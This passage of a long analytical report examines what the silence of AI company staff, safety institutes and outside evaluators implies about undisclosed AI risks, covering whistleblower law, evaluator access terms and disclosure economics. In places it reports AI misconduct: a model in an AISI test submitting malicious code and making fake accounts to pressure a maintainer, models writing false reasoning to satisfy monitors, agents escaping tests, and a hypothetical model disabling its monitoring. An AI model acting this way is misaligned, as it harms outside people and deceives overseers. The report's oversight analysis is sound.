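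OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the affair. Anthropic later published its own, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, was glad it had done so without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. Google DeepMind still had no public policy in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct does, however, list internal channels and forbid retaliation. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

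### Reasons for silence that remain

OpenAI dropped the terms that barred former employees from criticising it, but the Right to Warn signers had complained about confidentiality terms, which are still normal in the industry. A former employee can now say that OpenAI is reckless, but she may still be breaking her contract if she describes the test result that convinced her. Confidentiality terms therefore allow general warnings but keep back the details anyone would need to check them.

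Money can still discourage staff from warning the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the pressure on companies to race. Giving up his equity makes his warning more credible, since few people would sacrifice so much money to say something they didn't believe. It also suggests that colleagues who share his worries but have a mortgage to pay might stay. Staff who remain hold shares that could lose value if the public believed a serious warning, so anyone who gave one could also cost their friends at the company money.

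Insiders who speak up also risk being fired, and their colleagues can rarely be sure of the reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will judge for themselves why it happened. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) makes a similar argument about further firings at OpenAI that autumn. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and the company may have had good reasons in every case. But even a justified firing can frighten employees out of speaking if they fear it was retaliation.

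The field is also small, and people who leave one AI company often want to work at another. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area, both members of a couple often work in the industry. Someone who doesn't fear for their own job may still keep quiet to protect their partner's.

Staff may also stay silent for two more honourable reasons. Someone who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen, or who knows exactly how agents escaped a test environment, may worry that publishing the details would help a terrorist or a less careful rival. She could warn in general terms, but then few people could judge whether she was right. She may also think she does more good by staying, because she can argue for another month of testing, and if she went public her replacement might care less. International Business Times' *OpenAI and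 Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers at both companies pressing for a bigger say over safety, which only people who stay can have. She may well be right to stay, but the public doesn't hear her warning.

### Whether staff know and trust their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no percentages for these interviews, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to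 talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Better figures may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI has designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. The survey will still depend on volunteers, and respondents need not name their employer, so it may show little about differences between companies.

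*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study that found 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety because they fear for their reputations. "AI workers" is broad enough to include many people who have never seen an unreleased frontier model, so it would be wrong to apply the figure to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The study was also about speaking up in meetings, which has far milder consequences than speaking out in a newspaper. If fear of embarrassment keeps people quiet among colleagues, it probably keeps more of them quiet in public.

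AI companies' whistleblowing policies differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on whether their policies explained how to report to outside authorities and confirmed the right to do so. Three scored 10 and three scored 0. For anonymous two-way communication with investigators, four scored 10 and three scored 0. Some of the zeros may reflect policies that a company kept private, but an employee's silence plainly means something different at a company that scored 10 than at one that scored 0.

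### What the law protects in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or making contracts that prevent them from reporting it. Three limits determine how much this raises the chance of a public warning.

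The act's first limit is that only a "covered employee" can safely report a danger that breaks no law. It defines this as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read that definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only a handful of people on a safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

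It is unclear which companies the act covers. It applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun training one, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. That same week, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for company staff, listed Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI and xAI among the developers that California and EU rules govern. A cautious employee might want legal advice before relying on either reading.

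The danger must also arise from a "catastrophic risk". The definitions on FindLaw limit this to a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack in June 2026, and expected roughly the damage it did, would probably not qualify.

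Finally, the act protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to the public or the press. Better protection for private reports could make public alarms rarer, because an employee who trusts the Attorney General has less reason to call a journalist. Outsiders might not hear of the first private report for a long time, if at all.

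Within those limits, the act has some force. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That makes retaliation easier to prove in cases like the one at OpenAI in January, though objections about child safety are unlikely to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter, which is part of what the Right to Warn signers wanted. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

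| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger provision | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, colleague able to investigate | In force |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | Government, manager, colleague able to investigate | In force |
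| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers, with some protection for relatives | A breach of the EU's AI Act | Employer, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | Employer or authorities | Proposed |

The second row matters more than it seems to because SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Any employee who reasonably believes her company has done so may therefore report a breach of the law, whatever her job. The EU's protection also depends on a breach. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe's reporting channel if no American office has the expertise to understand them. California's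 Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate with bipartisan support in May 2025 and went to committee. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Capitol Releases lists reinstatement and back pay among its remedies. In June 2026 its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Rep. Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, contains its own version. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still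 weighing changes to the defence bill. Until Congress passes one of these measures, an AI employee in a state without its own protections has little federal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Beri and Baker conclude from their 30 cases that whistleblower programmes work better when they offer money, protection and anonymity. SB 53 offers some protection, anonymity only inside the company, and no money.

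### What staff said in 2026

Despite this, AI employees spoke out a great deal in 2026. On 28 July, staff at frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200.

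Signing the letter took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI itself as saying that the world would at some point need to pace AI development. The Hugging Face attack had become public a week earlier, and Sam Altman was saying much the same as OpenAI in interviews, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also revealed no specific danger. It is good evidence that many employees worry about the pace of AI, but not that they would defy an employer who wanted them quiet.

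An earlier letter is better evidence that staff will defy their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. The signatories opposed a deal their managers might want. But the dispute was already public, so nobody had to disclose a secret.

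In September, KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* described another in a series of employees who had publicly quit over safety. Some employees spoke out without quitting, including Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote publicly that month that development was quickly outpacing the company's ability to keep it safe.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the most alarming account, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said recent advances had made internal models difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes wrote out false reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost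 touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal did not by itself make it safe. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company denied that staff have these fears, and both replies could be true even if the fears are justified.

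### Why general fears leak more easily than specific facts

More than two dozen people talked to one journalist about a highly sensitive subject at two closely watched companies, so it is hard to believe that AI employees are too frightened to talk at all. But the article does not identify a model, the test it failed or the date, and an outsider would need such details to check the claim.

Anonymity probably explains part of this. If a company reads about a worry over internal models that 200 employees share, it has 200 suspects, but if it reads about a test result that only five people saw, it has five. An anonymous source can therefore pass on a common worry at little risk, while someone who knows a specific fact can hardly reveal it without being identified. Journalists also like to confirm a story with several people, which is easy for a widespread fear and may be impossible for a fact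 that only two people know.

Insiders revealed some specific facts in 2026, such as OpenAI's late discovery of the RubyGems attack, but by then large investigations were under way and many people knew. The few OpenAI staff who had seen the agents' message board in May and June did not warn the public. They may not have understood its importance, so their silence doesn't prove that fear or contracts stopped them. But it fits the pattern that facts leak after many people know them, although warnings would be most useful earlier.

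### When a silent workforce should reassure

There is still a good argument that some silences are reassuring. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, and many of them took the job because they wanted AI to be safe. Reporters who cover the industry closely would welcome their calls. Company leaders now voice fears in public that would have sounded disloyal a few years ago, which makes it less risky for everyone below them to speak. AIWI looked at six named whistleblowers in the field and found that some change at the company followed in every case. This may encourage people who think speaking is futile, though a sample of people who became known for speaking is skewed towards success. The law also protects whistleblowers more than it did in 2024.

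Suppose a danger were so obvious that 1,000 employees knew of it. If they were as likely to speak as the 500 insiders in the previous section, with the same 50% chance of a shared cause for silence, there would be about an 18% chance that all of them stayed silent for a year. Their silence would then lower a 20% prior probability of such a danger to about 4%. That is substantial reassurance, even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how much contracts and career concerns deter staff from speaking. It is also a strong objection to any claim that OpenAI has spent a year concealing a catastrophe that most of its staff witnessed.

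Few of the most important dangers are widely known. Companies sensibly restrict access to their strongest models because a stolen model could do great harm, but this also reduces the number of people who could warn of a danger.

Departures can make silence even weaker evidence of safety, because the people most willing to speak are often the first to leave. Suppose a team of 20 would all know if a model became dangerous. In that case, five outspoken members would each have a 10% chance of going public within a year, and the other fifteen would each have a 0.1% chance. There is then a 58% chance that all 20 stay silent about a real danger, and a year of silence lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 13%. Now suppose the five resign in protest before the danger appears, and the company replaces them with people like the other fifteen. The chance of silence rises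 to 98%, so a silent year barely changes the outsider's 20% estimate. After five public warnings, outsiders may expect another if things get worse, even though the people most likely to give it have left.

When a company's safety staff resign one after another, outsiders have reason to raise their estimate of undisclosed risk. But they can no longer learn from the silence that follows.

Whether staff warn the public also depends on the company. Most of the individual warnings and leaks in 2026 came from people at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety is a common reason for joining and reporters have many contacts. A developer that hires few people who worry about safety, and has no policy on where to raise concerns, could build a model as dangerous as theirs without any employee thinking of calling a journalist. A reader who ranked companies by the number of insiders complaining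 would then put that developer among the safest.

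## What AI safety institutes and outside evaluators may publish

Employees who are afraid to speak might hope that an outside organisation will warn the public for them, but its freedom to do so depends largely on its agreement with the developer. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and government institutes do not forfeit equity in OpenAI by criticising it. However, these organisations usually see an unreleased model only because its developer agreed to show it to them, and the agreement often limits what they can publish.

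### Government institutes test by agreement

In Britain, the developer decides whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests its model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had written to the minister for AI about the Hugging Face attack. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

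By December the government sounded confident. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed with his American counterparts Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model. Chris Elmore replied for the government that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment. He did not say whether AISI had tested the paused model, or mention the one that Anthropic had declined to submit. Someone who read only his answer could easily think that AISI tests every important model.

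The American centre, CAISI, also works through agreements with companies, and it focuses on national security. Such a body could do its job by telling the developer and other parts of government about a danger, without ever telling the public.

The developer may also decide what the public reads about an institute's findings. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI judged which findings were relevant to the safety of its own product.

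When AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing wrong. It may also never have received the model, may have told only the developer about a problem, or may have withheld a finding because the details would help an attacker. Two of its leaders, Ilott and Leung, candidly acknowledged in 2024 that it could not publish everything, but they could hardly say which of these reasons explained a particular silence.

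### When AISI had its own incident to report

In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October AISI published its investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

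AISI admitted the incident and also replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An institute mainly concerned with its reputation would not have publicised that its own test had exposed a stranger to this behaviour.

The case is weaker evidence about other secrets, because someone outside AISI might have disclosed this one first. The malicious code went to a project outside AISI's control, the maintainer had dealt with the fake accounts, and Anthropic had its own reasons to investigate. If AISI discovered a dangerous ability inside a sealed test, no outsiders would have seen it.

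Testers at other organisations had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. So an evaluator can have reason to withhold information about problems with its own testing, as well as the developer's confidential information.

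### METR's pilot and the silent exit

METR obtained unusually free terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

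None of the four had the right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR had needed a company's approval under some earlier arrangements. For example, OpenAI had reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had taken out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

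METR warned about small rogue deployments, but it also concluded that the agents could not yet make one very hard for a company to detect and stop. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

A company could leave the pilot before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. The report therefore covers only the four companies that stayed. There is no sign that a fifth took part and left, but a silent exit would not have been visible to the public.

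To see how much information the public loses when developers can leave a pilot silently, suppose half of all developers never join one, for reasons unrelated to safety. Of those that join, 50% of the developers with a serious hidden problem leave after seeing METR's findings, as do 5% of the others. If METR announced departures, an outsider who had put the chance of a serious problem at 20% should raise it to 71% when a developer left. With silent exits, she knows only that the developer is missing from the report. That is true of 75% of the developers with a problem and 52.5% of those without one, so her estimate rises only to 26%. She would also give 26% to a developer that never joined, although its chance of having a problem is still 20%.

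METR also let companies redact or anonymise their information, and mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It wrote that several interesting details had been removed without a note. A reader interested in something other than those conclusions, such as how well one of the four companies monitors its agents, therefore can't tell whether METR had more to say about it.

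METR volunteered all this and also described its own motives. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, which influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and made METR slower to dispute redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

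A reader commenting on METR's summary took this to mean that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, and that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator". METR gave a narrower reason for leaving those claims out, and any careful researcher drops claims she can't defend. But she is more likely to find a claim indefensible if it would annoy someone she depends on. This bias probably affects borderline criticisms more than it would affect a finding that agents had escaped. METR's silence about which of the four companies had the worst safeguards is not evidence, because METR had decided not to invite the comparison.

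### The redactions in METR's November assessment

METR's next study was redacted much more heavily. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers, but could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published.

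Anthropic told METR that it had removed most of the key evidence to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

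A small disagreement about wording shows why it helps when an evaluator can read a company's private documents and discuss them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private one, and outsiders learned this only because METR was free to compare them.

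On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the omitted material was highly commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify.

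Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that this was no reason to refuse to show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. White's letter does not answer this point. A committee might leak the material, and Anthropic may worry about that, but the risk is much smaller than the risk from publication.

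Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence, and he supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. METR's official review was more tentative, calling it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold.

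Heavy redaction is poor evidence that the hidden material is frightening, because Anthropic would want to protect its training metrics either way. It does show that something other than the published benchmark trends persuaded METR. But the redaction terms allowed METR to freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so if it had concluded that Anthropic's current models were likely to cause a catastrophe, it could have said so, though perhaps not why.

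### Anthropic's October terms and OpenAI's November terms

While that assessment was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. We can therefore infer more from METR's silence about Anthropic than from Accenture's.

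OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Each has a defined task. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to work against their developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
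|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six staff | Selected models, data, records and researchers, for a team of six over four months |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about this | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions, and that OpenAI declined to attest to a finding |

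Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model once disabled its own monitoring, and Apollo can find no record of this. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

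Readers can learn more from a refusal they can see than from a missing paragraph. For example, OpenAI might refuse to confirm an employee's statement 60% of the time when it revealed a real danger, and 20% of the time when it didn't, because OpenAI has commercial secrets too. A reader who had estimated a 20% chance of danger should then raise that estimate to 43% after seeing a refusal. If Apollo had to keep quiet about refusals, the reader would not know there was anything to react to. However, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI which statement it wants confirmed, and if only three engineers could have made it, they may decide not to talk to Apollo at all.

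Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but objects that the agreements fall short of a promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire finds a problem and OpenAI's researchers fix it, the public may not hear about it, even though both have done their jobs.

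OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay of a few months would matter a great deal for a model that OpenAI replaces within the year.

On paper, Anthropic's access is broader, but Apollo's agreement is more specific about how Apollo must report what it couldn't establish. Apollo's two reports will each list the questions it couldn't assess, which nearly meets Lange's conditions for learning from a silent document.

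### Why an evaluator might hold back

Even an evaluator with the right to publish may prefer not to. Under a policy on confidential information that METR described in February 2026, its staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved know which company's model it is. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. One easy mistake the policy lists is confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination.

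These are sensible precautions, and companies would share much less without them. They also mean that nobody can learn anything from what METR's staff don't say in conversation or online. A METR researcher who spends an evening discussing AI risk without mentioning Google may know nothing about Google's newest model, or may have spent the week testing it. The policy is meant to keep outsiders from telling which. Until METR publishes something, they often can't establish even the first premise, that METR examined the model.

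Secrecy about which models an evaluator has seen also weakens an incentive to speak. An evaluator that knew of a danger and kept quiet would face severe blame if the danger then killed people and the public found out it had known. But if the public never learns which models the evaluator had seen, it can't blame the evaluator for failing to warn about them.

METR could lose the goodwill of any single company and still pay its staff, so money is a smaller problem for it than for most auditors, whose clients pay them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

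Companies give METR access to models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model), which it uses in research and engineering as well as in evaluations. Without this support, however, METR could not do the same work. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence. METR easily meets the financial criterion, but operational independence is harder for anyone who assesses a company's secret models, because only the company can supply them.

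Personal ties may also affect what evaluators publish. Onwurah's letter to the minister was partly about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, so the case is not evidence about AISI, but it shows how closely the people who make AI policy and the people who build AI can be connected. Evaluators who spend four months working inside OpenAI will make friends there. Those friendships help them hear about problems that strangers wouldn't, but may also make those problems harder to publish.

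The evaluators are also connected to one another. METR is a partner of AISI, belongs to a consortium run by NIST (CAISI's parent agency), and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR and AISI are both silent about a model, it may be partly because of the same conversations.

METR's record is the best evidence against these worries. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, METR reported, found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic then gave METR more access in August than METR had expected, and more again in October, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies punished criticism. METR also reported two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models,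 though it believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

This evidence is good but limited, because no evaluator has yet told the public that a company should not release a particular model and then tried to get access to the next one. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research, METR criticised the reasoning but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was worrying, but it was unlikely to hurt the company's business. According to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic was then preparing for what could be the largest ever stock market flotation. Companies may tolerate a finding that reflects well on their engineers more readily than one that would stop a launch.

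There is also a serious safety argument for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that the removed details could show other labs how to go faster. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing the methods that speed it up would increase the danger. But withholding those details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

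One way to check is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. The public then has to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about what Anthropic removed.

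Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the public should need to trust METR less as well. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she wants outsiders to see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. One reason is that a company could otherwise choose an overly friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell. Redactions and limited staff will always leave some gaps in the published evidence. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR published its methods but not the prompts it gave the AI models that helped with the analysis.

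### What silence is worth under each set of terms

These arrangements can be ranked by how much an outsider should be reassured when an evaluator finishes its work without raising an alarm about a danger at a named company. Suppose every evaluator privately reaches an alarming conclusion about 70% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases. The arrangements then differ only in how many of those conclusions leave no public trace. The percentages in the third column are guesses, chosen to show how much this difference matters.

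| Arrangement | How an alarm could disappear | Alarms that leave no trace | A 20% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | METR plays down a borderline finding | 10% | 9% |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, within its four claims | As above, or a dispute over confidentiality holds up the report | 25% | 11% |
| METR's pilot of February and March | The company leaves silently, or redacts without a note | 50% | 15% |
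| AISI or CAISI | The institute tells only the developer or the government | 75% | 17% |
| No known evaluation | Nobody may have looked | All | 20% |

The first two could easily change places. Apollo has promised to list what it couldn't assess, so its silence about the four claims might be as informative as METR's about Anthropic. Its silence about anything outside those claims is uninformative. For example, Apollo isn't checking whether models can help with biological weapons.

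METR's pilot ranks third because the question is about a named company. It would rank higher if the question were about the whole industry, since no company could block the overall conclusion. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to rank. OpenAI had the right to block some of the conclusions, which was a worse term than any in the pilot, but such a right does little harm when the evaluator can tell readers, as METR did, that the company's review changed nothing.

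The institutes rank low on the list because they are discreet, though they may be better than anyone else at finding some dangers. AISI could move up without publishing sensitive details by disclosing every model it has tested, the dangers it tested for, and whether it is withholding anything. Readers would then know that it never received the model Anthropic withheld, and would not mistake its silence about that model for a sign that the model had passed.

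Apollo has just begun its four months at OpenAI, so if it publishes nothing before spring, that will be evidence only that it is still working.

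## Chosen silence and the rules that make it informative

Evaluators and employees often stay silent because a contract with the company stops them from speaking. A company that withholds its own test results, however, chooses to do so, and outsiders can sometimes infer the results from that choice. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly as it applies to salesmen and share prices. They found that, under the right conditions, nobody can profit by hiding bad news.

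### Why hiding bad news can fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may print the exact number on the box, a minimum such as "at least three", or nothing, but he may not lie. If he prints nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

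Competition would push good sellers to disclose, to distinguish themselves from bad ones. More surprisingly, Grossman found that a monopolist faces the same pressure, even when his customers buy from him only once.

Economists call the process unravelling. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. The remaining silent students now average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs, and so on until silence implies a 2.0.

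Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may describe them vaguely but not falsely. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also admitted that his proof makes an extreme assumption, that the buyer can detect concealment and so can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Taken together, the two models need these conditions:

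1. The silent party has the information, and listeners know that it does.
2. It can't lie.
3. Disclosure costs nothing, and anyone can check what it discloses.
4. Listeners agree about which news is good, and the silent party wants them to think well of it.
5. Listeners are sceptical enough to assume the worst.

Several of these conditions don't hold for AI companies. Outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run. Some results would help an attacker or a rival if published. Listeners also disagree about what counts as good news. If a model can replace a junior researcher, investors may be delighted and regulators alarmed, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want to overstate or understate the result.

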